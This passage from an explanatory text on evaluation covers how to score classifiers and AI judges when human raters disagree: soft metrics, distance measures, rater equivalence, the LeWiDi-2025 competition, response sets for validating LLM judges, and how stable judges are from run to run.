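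The soft scores ranked three trained systems in much the same order as the ordinary scores did, but were more useful for distinguishing between bad outputs. One set of random predictions followed the typical labels for each sound, and a second set had those patterns shuffled among the sounds. F1 with a separately tuned threshold for each sound was almost the same for both sets, at 0.27 and 0.26, while soft F1 was 0.36 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

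### Measuring the distance between prediction and opinion

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) uses the same overlap to define soft accuracy. Adding up the overlap for every possible answer gives the share of people's judgments that the model predicted correctly. For a yes-or-no question, this is 1 − |q − θ|. In a comparison of six metrics, the paper's soft metric correlated best with people's preferences between predictions, but the correlation was modest.

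Other metrics measure how far the prediction is from the votes. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. If the yes rate is 0.66 and the prediction is 0.90, the "yes" and "no" shares are each off by 0.24, so the distance is 0.48. A perfect prediction has a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 2.

Cross-entropy measures how surprising people's answers are under the prediction:

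H = −θ × log₂ q − (1 − θ) × log₂(1 − q).

With the same numbers, H = 0.66 × 0.15 + 0.34 × 3.32 = 1.23 bits. The best possible prediction, 0.66, still has a cross-entropy of 0.92 bits, because nobody can know how the next visitor will vote. A prediction of 1 has an infinite cross-entropy, since it gives zero probability to the "no" votes that a third of visitors would cast.

The Wasserstein distance suits ordered scales. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into another (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025)). Suppose half of a bar's visitors give it 4 out of 5 for romance and half give it 5. One model predicts half 3s and half 4s, and another predicts half 1s and half 4s. Both have a Manhattan distance of 1, because each puts half of the answers on the wrong rating. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model, where half of the answers must move two points, from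 3 to 5, and 2 for the second, where half must move four points, from 1 to 5.

### What a few votes do to these scores

Evaluators have to use the observed share of "yes" votes in place of θ, so when there are few votes, even a perfect prediction appears wrong. The table gives average scores over many places with a yes rate of 0.66.

| Votes per place | Manhattan, predicting 0.66 | Manhattan, predicting 1 | Soft F1, predicting 0.66 | Soft F1, predicting 1 |
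|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.80 |

With one vote per place, the model that predicts 1 scores better on both metrics than the model that predicts the true yes rate. A single vote is 0 or 1, so a prediction of 0.66 never matches it, while a prediction of 1 matches it two thirds of the time. With three votes, the true yes rate scores better, but its lead on soft F1 is only a quarter of what it would be with unlimited votes. The Wasserstein distance has the same problem, because for yes-or-no questions it is half the Manhattan distance.

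Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem. Its formula multiplies θ and 1 − θ by numbers that depend only on the prediction, so replacing θ with the observed share doesn't change the average result. A prediction of 0.66 averages 0.92 bits whether each place has one vote or a thousand, although the average varies less with more votes.

An evaluator who prefers the other metrics can simulate the score a perfect model would get with the available number of votes, and report it beside the real model's score. A Manhattan distance of 0.45 is poor if a perfect model would score 0.05, but good if a perfect model would score 0.40.

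### A competition to predict disagreement

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, which Sorensen and Choi's system won, used four datasets:

| Question | Items | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic is this reply, from 1 to 6? | 7,036 | 4 to 6 |
| Is this reply ironic? (nine languages) | 18,778 | About 5 on average |
| How close in meaning are these two questions, from −5 to 5? | 500 | The same 4 people |
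| Does this sentence follow from that one, contradict it or neither? | 500 | The same 4 people |

The last dataset consists of the first-round labels from the VariErr study. Teams predicted the proportions of answers to each item in one track and each rater's answer in the other. Fifteen teams took part.

Earlier competitions in the series scored predicted proportions by cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped cross-entropy because Rizzi and colleagues had found in 2024 that it has several counterintuitive properties. They used the Manhattan distance for irony and sentence pairs and the Wasserstein distance for the two numerical scales. Both distances are easier to interpret because a perfect match scores 0, but with about five votes per item, they lack cross-entropy's resistance to noise.

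The table shows the distances for the top three systems in the first track. The baseline gives every item the most common pattern of answers in the training data.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Similar questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (Sorensen and Choi) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| DeMeVa | 0.79 | 0.47 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| twinhter | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Baseline | 1.17 | 0.52 | 3.23 | 0.60 |

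Opt-ICL and DeMeVa gave large language models examples of each rater's past answers. The third-placed system, twinhter, was a smaller model trained on text-rater pairs, and it did best on the two small datasets. The distances are not comparable between columns because the largest possible Wasserstein distance is 5 for sarcasm and 10 for similar questions. Opt-ICL's results are 15 and 12 percent of those maximums.

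Noise in the votes may account for much of the distance on irony. Always guessing the more common answer was wrong for about 32 percent of individual votes. If every reply had a yes rate of 0.32 and five randomly chosen people rated it, a model that predicted this rate exactly would still have a Manhattan distance of about 0.35. The real minimum is lower because some replies are much less contested than others, but it is well above zero.

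Systems that know who voted can do better than this minimum by predicting those people's votes. All three leading systems derived the proportions from predictions for individual raters. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for people outside the training data. A map company would need such predictions, because most of the people who read its labels have never voted.

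On the two small datasets, the leading systems also used the raters' written explanations. The task is much easier if a system's input includes the explanation for the item it has to label, because the explanation often reveals the answer.

### Rankings that change with the metric

Some teams did well in one track and badly in the other. On irony, BoN Appetit beat the baseline at predicting proportions, with a distance of 0.47 against 0.52, but it got 41 percent of individual answers wrong, compared with the baseline's 32 percent. This can happen because errors about individuals cancel out in the proportion. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla call a reply ironic, and Dev and Eve do not. A system that predicts "yes" from only Carla, Dev and Eve gets the proportion exactly right, even though it is wrong about four of the five people.

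Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, compared five models of individual raters on the competition's four datasets, using the competition's metrics and some others. The models' ranking changed substantially with the metric, and no model was consistently best.

An earlier survey, *Learning from Disagreement*, also found that the relative performance of methods for training on conflicting labels depended critically on the form of evaluation (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021). But under both ordinary and soft scoring, training directly on soft labels beat training on gold labels when a large dataset had many good judgments per item. For other datasets, combining gold and soft labels generally did best under ordinary scoring.

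The right way for a company to compare models on disagreement therefore depends on its purpose. It should compare their predicted proportions if it wants to show visitors a percentage, and their predictions for individuals if it wants to recommend bars to particular people.

### Matching proportions or making good decisions

Many maps show a label instead of a percentage, and a model that predicts proportions more accurately can assign labels less accurately. Suppose a bar's yes rate is 0.70 and the cut-off for a label is 0.66. One model predicts 0.60 and wrongly leaves the bar unlabelled. Another predicts 0.95 and labels it correctly. Soft F1, soft accuracy, cross-entropy and the Manhattan distance would all rank the first model higher.

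Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, object to soft metrics for this reason. They propose scoring decisions instead, with a separate cost for a mistake on each item. For an item with several votes, the cost is the size of

Δ = ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)).

If ten raters split six to four, the cost of a mistake is ln(7/5), or 0.34. If all ten say yes, it is ln(11), or 2.40, about seven times as much. The normalized excess cost is then

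NEC = total cost of the items the software got wrong / total cost of all items.

If all items have the same cost, this is the ordinary error rate.

| Task | Source of the costs | Error rate | Normalized excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Votes | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys in photographs | Votes | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| High blood pressure | Distance from the medical threshold | 21.7% | 14.8% |
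| Wild or cultivated plants | An AI model's confidence ratings | 11.7% | 10.4% |

The comment filter made most of its mistakes on comments that divided the raters, which can't be seen from the error rate alone. But the new score rarely changes which model looks best, as its rank correlation with the error rate was about 0.95 to 0.98. Training models with these penalties also didn't consistently improve them.

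Kang and Mussmann also tried weighting each error by the difference between the shares of "yes" and "no" votes, which is equivalent to scoring against one random rater. This gave a similar result for toxic comments, 1.6 percent, but a version based on entropy gave 0.9 percent. An evaluator should therefore choose the formula before seeing the results.

For Google's labels, the natural cost of a mistake is the distance between the place's yes rate and the 0.66 cut-off. On the invented map's list of 100 labelled places, the software mislabelled the 20 places at 0.40, at a cost of 0.26 each, or 5.2 in total. Mislabelling the 40 places at 0.95 would have added 0.29 each, or 11.6, and the 40 places exactly on the cut-off add nothing. The normalized excess cost is therefore 5.2 / 16.8, or 31 percent. This is higher than the error rate of 20 percent because the places the software mislabelled are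 well away from the cut-off.

Basing the penalty for a mistake on votes has two weaknesses. First, the penalty depends on the number of raters as well as how much they agree. It is 2.40 when ten raters are unanimous but only 1.39 when three are. Second, a mistake with a low penalty can still be harmful. If a comment insults a group that has few members among the raters, the vote may be split because most raters missed the insult. Kang and Mussmann recommend using a varied pool of raters and checking whether the low-penalty items concern particular groups.

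### How many people the software is worth

A manager can't tell from these numbers whether a score is good, because a cross-entropy of 0.80 bits might be excellent for "romantic" but very poor for "has high chairs". Resnick and colleagues propose comparing the software with panels of people on the same items. The software's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel whose combined votes predict other people's votes as well as the software does.

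Suppose an evaluator has ten votes on each of several hundred places. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Set aside one vote per place as the answer to predict.
2. Draw a panel of k people from the other nine votes and combine their votes into a prediction.
3. Score the panel's prediction and the software's prediction against the vote that was set aside.
4. Repeat with many random divisions of the votes, and average the scores.
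5. Do this for every panel size from one to nine.

A power curve plots the average score against panel size. Rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the software's score. If the curve never reaches that score, the evaluator can say only that the software's rater equivalence is at least nine people.

The power curve below is for the 100 labelled places on the invented map, where 72.4 percent of votes are "yes". Lower cross-entropy is better.

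| People on the panel | Cross-entropy of the panel's prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 (predict 72.4 percent everywhere) | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.794 |
| 3 | 0.776 |
| No limit | 0.679 |

Software that scored 0.80 would fall between the scores for one person and two people. Drawing a straight line between those two scores gives a rater equivalence of 1.74, which corresponds to asking two people about 74 percent of the places and one person about the rest.

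The software and the panels must predict the same votes. Comparing the software's agreement with a majority vote to one person's agreement with another would be misleading. At places with a yes rate of 0.66, software that always outputs yes matches the majority of 25 people about 95 percent of the time, while two people match each other 55 percent of the time. The same software matches a single person 66 percent of the time, so its real advantage is 11 points instead of 40.

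### Why a weak way of combining votes flatters the software

The panel estimates in the table are not simply shares of "yes" votes, because those shares can differ widely from how other visitors would vote. If one visitor says yes, the share is 100 percent, but only 78 percent of the next visitors to such places would agree. A single no makes the share 0 percent, though 57 percent of the next visitors would say yes.

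Resnick and colleagues use these more realistic figures as the panel's predictions. Their Anonymous Bayesian Combiner estimates them from the other items in the dataset, without regard to who cast each vote. If 90 percent of the other items with two "yes" votes and one "no" received "yes" as their next vote, it predicts a 90 percent chance of another "yes" for a new item with the same votes.

Panels that reported their raw shares would score far worse. Even if we limit their predictions to between 1 and 99 percent to avoid infinite penalties, one person would score 2.09 bits on the invented map, two people 1.36 and three people 1.09. The software's 0.80 would beat the panel of three, even though it provides less information than two people's votes. Predicting 72.4 percent for every place, without asking anyone, would also beat that panel.

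Resnick and colleagues prove that, given enough items, their combiner produces the best possible panel scores under cross-entropy, and therefore the lowest rater equivalence. The proof also covers other proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report the true probability. It does not cover F1 or simple agreement.

### Three classifiers compared with people

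The paper's first case study evaluates software that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Between 10 and 20 people had rated each of 23,179 comments, and the analysis used a random sample of 2,000. The software had a rater equivalence of 4.24, which rose to 7.63 after Resnick and colleagues calibrated its probabilities. Calibration hardly changed how well the software ranked the comments, so the improvement came from more accurate probabilities.

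The software's developers had reported that it did better than groups of three people but worse than groups of five. They had used the majority of ten raters as the correct answer, and their sample contained extra comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked. The estimated rater equivalence of 7.63 is also quite uncertain, because adding an eighth person to a panel of seven barely improves its predictions. A tiny change in the software's score can therefore move the estimate by several people.

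A classifier of news credibility did much worse. Thirty crowd workers had rated each of 1,377 news events, and the software predicted how many would call an event "certainly accurate". Its published precision and recall were between 50 and 75 percent, but its rater equivalence was only 0.48, so asking one person about every second event would have been slightly more informative.

The software sorted events into four groups by the percentage of workers it predicted would say "certainly accurate". In the group with predictions over 90 percent, 83.1 percent of workers said so, compared with 77.7 percent in the group with predictions under 60 percent. The average for all events was 79.7 percent, so knowing an event's group barely improved on guessing the average.

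The last case treats Reddit votes as a classifier. People said which of two images posted on Reddit they preferred, and the classifier predicted that they would choose the one with more net upvotes. Its rater equivalence was 2.39, so a poll of three people would be more informative, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. When panels reported their raw shares instead of using the Bayesian combiner, the classifier's rater equivalence appeared to be 11.41.

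Resnick and colleagues do not establish why so many votes contain so little information. Reddit users may have different tastes from the people in the survey, or an image's votes may depend on when it was posted and how many people saw it. Either explanation would be a warning for a company that relies on large numbers of votes from its own website.

### When a high rater equivalence is not enough

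Rater equivalence compares software with people, who can be poor predictors of one another. On the invented map, asking three visitors improves the cross-entropy only from 0.850 to 0.776, while knowing every place's yes rate would lower it to 0.679. Software could therefore match three people on this map and still miss more than half of the possible improvement. Manual review by one or two people may also be a low standard.

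A company may therefore need a minimum score as well. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a website that will moderate comments only if its decisions would agree with people's judgments at least 80 percent of the time. If neither software nor human panels can reach that level, the software's rater equivalence is irrelevant.

The result also depends on whose votes the evaluator sets aside for scoring. Software could match a panel of five people when it predicts couples' votes on "cozy" but do worse than one person when it predicts parents' votes. An evaluator who knows each voter's group can draw a separate power curve for each group.

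Rater equivalence can also change once people know the software is in use. Resnick and colleagues describe authors who tailor their papers to an AI reviewer after learning what it rewards. Café owners could similarly add "candlelit" to their websites even if their cafés have no candles. A panel of visitors would notice this, but the software might label many more cafés romantic.

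## Checking AI judges that rate AI outputs

Developers of AI systems often need ratings of far more outputs than people could read, so many use an AI judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of human raters. The judge receives a chatbot's reply and a question such as "Is this reply toxic?", often with a scoring guide, and returns a label or a grade. Some judges instead compare two replies to the same request and pick the more helpful one.

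Evaluators usually check an AI judge by having several people rate a sample of outputs, combining their ratings into one gold label per output, and counting how often the judge matches it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) traces the popularity of AI judges to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which reported that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80 percent of the time.

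This check has the weaknesses of any score against a majority vote. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) identifies a further problem in how the votes are collected. Most rating forms make raters choose one answer even when they consider more than one reasonable.

### When a rater would accept both answers

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a photograph of a homemade lasagne, and the chatbot replies that the lasagne could be used to resurface a road. A rater has to say whether the reply is toxic. "Yes" is reasonable if the user wanted encouragement, and "no" if the user enjoys being teased. The rater doesn't know which is the case, but has to choose one answer.

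Guerdan and colleagues call this a forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which raters tick every answer they consider reasonable. Let a be the share of people who accept only "yes", b the share who accept both answers, and f the probability that someone who accepts both ticks "yes" when forced to choose. If nobody makes a mistake, then

share who tick "yes" = a + f × b,

share who accept "yes" = a + b.

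A forced choice reveals only the first share, and many combinations of a, b and f produce the same value.

| Accept only "yes" | Accept both | Those who accept both tick "yes" | Tick "yes" when forced | Accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 40% | Half the time | 30% | 50% |
| 30% | 40% | Never | 30% | 70% |

Collecting more forced choices doesn't show how many people accept "yes". A thousand votes would show more precisely that 30 percent of people tick "yes", but the share who accept it could still be 30, 50 or 70 percent. Soft labels have the same limitation if they come from forced choices. In an earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, the response sets can be recovered only if the form offers an option for every combination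 of answers. A yes-or-no question would therefore need a third option for people who find both answers reasonable. That option should be separate from "I don't know", which a rater might choose after failing to understand the joke.

Forced choices can lead an evaluator to select the wrong judge if people and models resolve the same ambiguity differently. Suppose that in a sample of 100 replies, everyone accepts only "no" for 60 and only "yes" for 20. The other 20 are like the lasagne reply in the last row of the table, so 70 percent of people tick "no" and the gold label is "not toxic". Two judges match people on the 80 clear replies, but on the other 20, Judge A outputs "no" and Judge B outputs "yes".

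| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the gold labels | 100 | 80 |
| Replies labelled toxic | 20 | 40 |
| Correct decisions if the company withholds replies that at least half of people accept as toxic | 80 | 100 |

The usual check would select Judge A, which would let through half of the replies that the company wants to withhold. If the company wanted to withhold only replies that most people would call toxic when forced to choose, Judge A would be the right choice. The company therefore has to settle its policy before it can choose a judge.

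### How much worse the selected judges were

The final version of the study covered 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Guerdan and colleagues selected judges using different measures of agreement with people, then tested how well each judge performed the task an evaluator would use it for. Judges selected by the standard method performed as much as 31 percent worse than judges selected using response sets. In an example from the guide to their code, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth when judges were compared using forced choices.

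The 31 percent is the largest difference found, so the usual loss is smaller. The test also somewhat favours response sets, because it counts an output as toxic if enough people include "toxic" among their acceptable answers. A measure built from response sets should predict success by that definition better than one that discards them. The result still matters to a company that wants to withhold anything a large share of people could reasonably call toxic, but less to one that wants each person's single best answer.

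A case in the earlier version shows how much depends on the definition. Guerdan and colleagues used a public dataset of online comments whose raters had made forced choices. The dataset had no response sets, so they varied β, the assumed probability that a rater who had not ticked "toxic" would also have accepted that label. They then measured how often each judge's decisions matched people's, using a cut-off of one half.

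| Assumed β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on agreement with the majority label at every value of β, although Mistral Small matched people's decisions far more often at the two highest values. A judge that called almost every comment toxic would produce the results in the Mistral Small column, because a higher β makes more comments count as toxic. If Mistral Small did this, the judge that ranked best at β = 0.4 would be of little use for telling toxic comments from non-toxic ones. If the choice of judge depends on β, evaluators should measure β instead of assuming a value.

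Guerdan and colleagues say that about 100 ratings in both formats are enough to reconstruct response sets for an existing dataset "with reasonable fidelity". For the lasagne reply, 70 percent of raters tick "no", and 40 percent of all raters tick "no" but also accept "yes". The share of "no" voters who also accept "yes", β, is therefore 40/70, or 0.57, and the share of all raters who accept "yes" is 30 + 0.57 × 70 = 70 percent. But β can differ greatly between outputs. Across the 100 replies in the example above, only 11 percent of "no" votes come from people who also accept "yes". Using that average for the lasagne reply would give 38 percent, below the cut-off of one half. The 100 ratings should therefore include plenty of contested outputs, and the evaluator should estimate β separately for them.

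The study's practical advice depends on what the evaluator can collect:

- For a new set of ratings, let people tick every reasonable answer, or add a "both" option. Then compare the share of people who accept each answer with the judge's corresponding share, using the mean squared error.
- For an existing set of forced choices, collect a small sample in both formats, or check whether the ranking of judges changes over a plausible range of β.
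- If neither is possible, compare the full proportions of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions.

The related Kullback–Leibler divergence is riskier because its value depends on which distribution comes first. In the study of online comments, with β set to zero, it selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one order and Mistral Small in the other.

Response sets may take less effort than forced choices on yes-or-no questions, because raters don't have to pick one answer when both seem reasonable, but they may take more effort when there are many options. Hasty answers have little effect on which judge is chosen, since the same human mistakes affect every judge's score. They can have a larger effect on an estimate of how many outputs are toxic.

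### Filtering outputs and estimating a share

Guerdan and colleagues measure an AI judge's decision consistency and its estimation bias separately. Decision consistency is the share of outputs on which the judge and the human raters fall on the same side of the cut-off. A company that filters outputs needs this to be high because it needs the right decision about each one. Estimation bias is the share of outputs that the judge places above the cut-off minus the share that the raters place above it. This measure suits a company that wants to know what share of its chatbot's replies are toxic, since it can tolerate mistakes that cancel out.

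Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are toxic according to the people whose views count. Judge C misses 50 of them and wrongly flags 50 others. Judge D misses 30 and wrongly flags none.

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 900 | 970 |
| Estimated share of toxic replies | 10% | 7% |
| Estimation bias | 0 | −3 points |

Judge C estimates the share of toxic replies more accurately, although Judge D is the better filter. Judge C's estimate is right only while its two kinds of mistake balance. If the chatbot's developers halved the number of toxic replies, Judge C would miss about 25 and wrongly flag about 53. Its estimate would be 7.8 percent when the true share was 5 percent, so the developers would underestimate their progress.

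Requiring one answer per rater can distort the estimate before any judge is involved. In the example with the 20 ambiguous replies, 20 percent of replies count as toxic by a majority of forced choices, but 40 percent are replies that at least half of people accept as toxic. Using few raters also causes errors. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per output differed from the whole population's decision on 30 percent of outputs. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested.

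### Corrections inherit the human label

A judge that has rated 100,000 replies gives a very stable percentage, but it can still be wrong. *LLMs Judging LLMs* points out that evaluations without gold labels account for sampling randomness but ignore uncertainty about the judge's quality. Statistical corrections address this by adding a small number of human labels.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator comes from medical screening, where a test with known error rates is used to estimate how common a disease is. If the judge flags a share q of all replies, then

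corrected share = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for the judge's recall, and FPR is its false positive rate. The evaluator estimates both from replies that people have labelled.

The correction depends on who provides the human labels. Suppose some of a chatbot's jokes are about a religious minority, and crowd workers and members of that minority label the same 1,000 replies. The judge flags the same 150 replies whichever group's labels it is compared with.

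| | Crowd workers' labels | Minority members' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled toxic | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 90 | 140 |
| Other replies flagged by the judge | 60 | 10 |
| Precision | 60% | 93% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Corrected share of toxic replies | 10% | 20% |

With the crowd workers' labels, the correction gives (0.15 − 0.067) / (0.90 − 0.067) = 0.10. With the minority members' labels, it gives (0.15 − 0.0125) / (0.70 − 0.0125) = 0.20. The judge's uncorrected rate of 0.15 is therefore too high by the crowd workers' standard and too low by the minority members'. The correction recovers exactly how often each group would have objected, but it can't show which group the company should have asked.

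Prediction-powered inference is a newer approach that corrects the judge's average directly:

corrected share = judge's average over all replies + average of (human label − judge's label) over the replies that people labelled.

The estimate is 15 − 5 = 10 percent with the crowd workers' labels and 15 + 5 = 20 percent with the minority members' labels. Adding the judge's ratings of 100,000 replies to 1,000 labels from minority members would reduce the standard error from about 1.3 percentage points to about 0.8, as much as more than doubling the number of human labels would. But if the human labels came from forced choices, or from the wrong people, the result would be a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that their findings call into question the reliability of this method as people use it.

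They also point out that prediction-powered inference usually treats a single human rating of each output as the gold label. It then estimates the average yes rate, which can differ from the share of outputs whose yes rate is above a cut-off. If 30 percent of people would call each of 1,000 replies toxic, the corrected estimate would be 30 percent, even though no reply is toxic by majority vote. Estimating the share above a cut-off requires many ratings of each labelled reply.

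Both corrections also need labelled replies that resemble the ones being measured. The basic form of prediction-powered inference requires the labelled replies to be a random sample of those being measured. Rogan–Gladen allows a different mix of toxic and harmless replies, but assumes the judge's two error rates stay the same. That assumption would fail if the company measured the error rates on one chatbot and applied them to another whose jokes were subtler.

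### When the same judge changes its answer

People often change their answers when they rate an item twice, and AI judges do too. Developers commonly try to prevent this by setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word instead of drawing at random. Ayyagari tested whether this works by running four judges ten times each on identical inputs through one Google cloud service.

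Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts between runs on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 requests where the judge compares a model's reply with a fixed alternative. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 percent, and the rate reached 9.7 percent for another judge. Gemini's changes were concentrated in close comparisons. On the requests where its verdict ever changed, it changed about 40 percent of the time. Ayyagari suspects tiny rounding differences in how the service processes many requests together, but did not isolate the cause.

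Random sampling makes AI judges less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on 29 tasks at a temperature of 1, and both changed about 14 percent of their verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each. When the models compared conversations, Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61 percent of the conversation pairs.

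Making a judge consistent doesn't make it accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the models classify summaries as faithful or unfaithful to their sources, and compared the results with human labels. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | No random drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
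| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off random sampling made each judge slightly less accurate than an average run, while taking the majority vote of three runs made it somewhat more accurate. The majority vote uses the variation between runs, which reflects the judge's uncertainty about close cases and is lost when sampling is turned off.

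Changes of this size may not matter much when comparing chatbots. In Ayyagari's study, ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge always produced the same top group of models, because the changed verdicts largely averaged out. The Claude Sonnet judges were less stable, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Switching to a different judge changed the results more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to do better, for example because it belonged to a newer generation. Gemini confirmed 12 of these expectations in every run, but only eight held for every judge that tested them. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked about 18 to 29 percent of model pairs in opposite orders. Some of that disagreement may come from a length limit that cut off the longer replies. Ayyagari recommends at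 least five runs per judge and results from more than one judge.

### Agreement on attributes, disagreement on the verdict

Two judges may prefer different replies because they perceive the replies differently or because they value different things. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They gave 21 AI judges 50,013 pairs of replies and asked for an overall preference. They asked separately which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

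Two judges agreed on 91.9 percent of the attribute comparisons when they preferred the same reply, and on 85.9 percent when they preferred different replies. In one case, 19 judges compared two home workout plans. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and the 18 with a stable judgment on insight rated plan A more insightful, but eight preferred one plan overall and 11 preferred the other.

These averages probably overstate the agreement. They exclude two judges whose answers depended heavily on which reply came first, and including those judges lowers one average from 85.9 to 83.6 percent. They also count only comparisons where both judges in a pair gave a definite answer and kept it when the replies switched order, which removes many close calls.

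Agreement was also much lower for some important attributes. When judges preferred different replies, they agreed on which was more harmful 91.5 percent of the time, but agreed only 64.2 percent of the time on which was more factually accurate and 66.0 percent on the correctness of the final answer. Accuracy and correctness are the attributes most likely to have a true answer, so error must account for much of this disagreement. Treating all disagreement between judges as a matter of taste would hide that error.

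Differences in priorities do explain part of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's preference from its attribute comparisons:

P(prefers reply A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Here d₁ is the comparison on the first attribute, w₁ is the weight the judge gives it, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a probability. The weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights were stable when Cao and colleagues estimated them from different halves of the data. Gemma 3, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

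The researchers then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from reference labels, some from people and some from AI systems. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset with obvious differences of style inflated the gain, which was about four points across the other 16. The weights also depended on who supplied the labels. For example, labelers tended to prefer the wordier reply in one dataset and the less wordy one in another.

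An evaluator could use this approach to check "helpful" in parts. The evaluator would need to test the judge's comparisons of correctness against known answers, and would need preferences from the people who will use the chatbot to check the weights. A small study by Cao and colleagues suggests that people, like the judges, agree more about individual attributes than about which response is better overall. On 21 selected pairs, seven people agreed on 92.8 percent of attribute comparisons but on only 57.6 percent of overall preferences. Because the study used so few people and hand-picked cases, it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

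### Repeated answers are not a sample of people

Some evaluators want an AI judge to estimate a reply's yes rate for an attribute such as "toxic". A tempting method is to ask the same judge several times and use the share of "yes" answers.

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) compared a model's answers with people's on 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a 2024 election in the German state of Saxony. People answered five questions about each post. For the two questions on which people agreed well, including whether a post was political, the study calculated the model's precision and recall against the majority vote. For the other three, it compared the average of five model runs with the share of people who said yes, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the two.

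| Model | "Is it intolerant?" | "Is it meant to amuse or provoke?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7B | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72B | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Lower scores are better, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models often follow the spread of human opinion better than large ones. But predicting 50 percent for every post would score 0.25 at worst, because no yes rate is more than 50 points from 50 percent. All four models in the table scored worse than 0.25 on the second question. On the first question, a model that rarely said "yes" would score well if most people had said "no" to most posts, so a low score is weak evidence that a model has learned where people disagree.

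The deeper problem is that a judge's variation between runs depends on its settings. Suppose a judge outputs "yes" with probability 0.8 at a temperature of 1. At temperature T, that probability becomes

0.8^(1/T) / (0.8^(1/T) + 0.2^(1/T)),

which is 94 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 67 percent at a temperature of 2. At zero it is 100 percent. The share of people who would say yes stays the same throughout. Five runs are five draws from one model, whereas five raters bring five different histories and standards.

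Asking several models produces more variation than asking one model repeatedly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had AI judges grade emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10. Switching judges changed the grades about 15 times as much as running the same judge again. That is a good reason to use several judges, but the variation among them need not match the variation among people. The judges may have learned from much the same text, and nobody has chosen them to represent the people who seek support.

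Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings of support conversations are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. They instead check whether different AI judges agree and whether the method recovers a known ordering of older and newer models. Their five judges were highly consistent, with an alpha of 0.91. But on a set of real support conversations, the judges' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.40 with people's own ratings, and 0.15 on a measure that handles ties better. Huang and colleagues accept that their checks don't replace a study in which people use the same scoring guide. Without such a study, high agreement among the judges could reflect a shared preference for replies that sound supportive.

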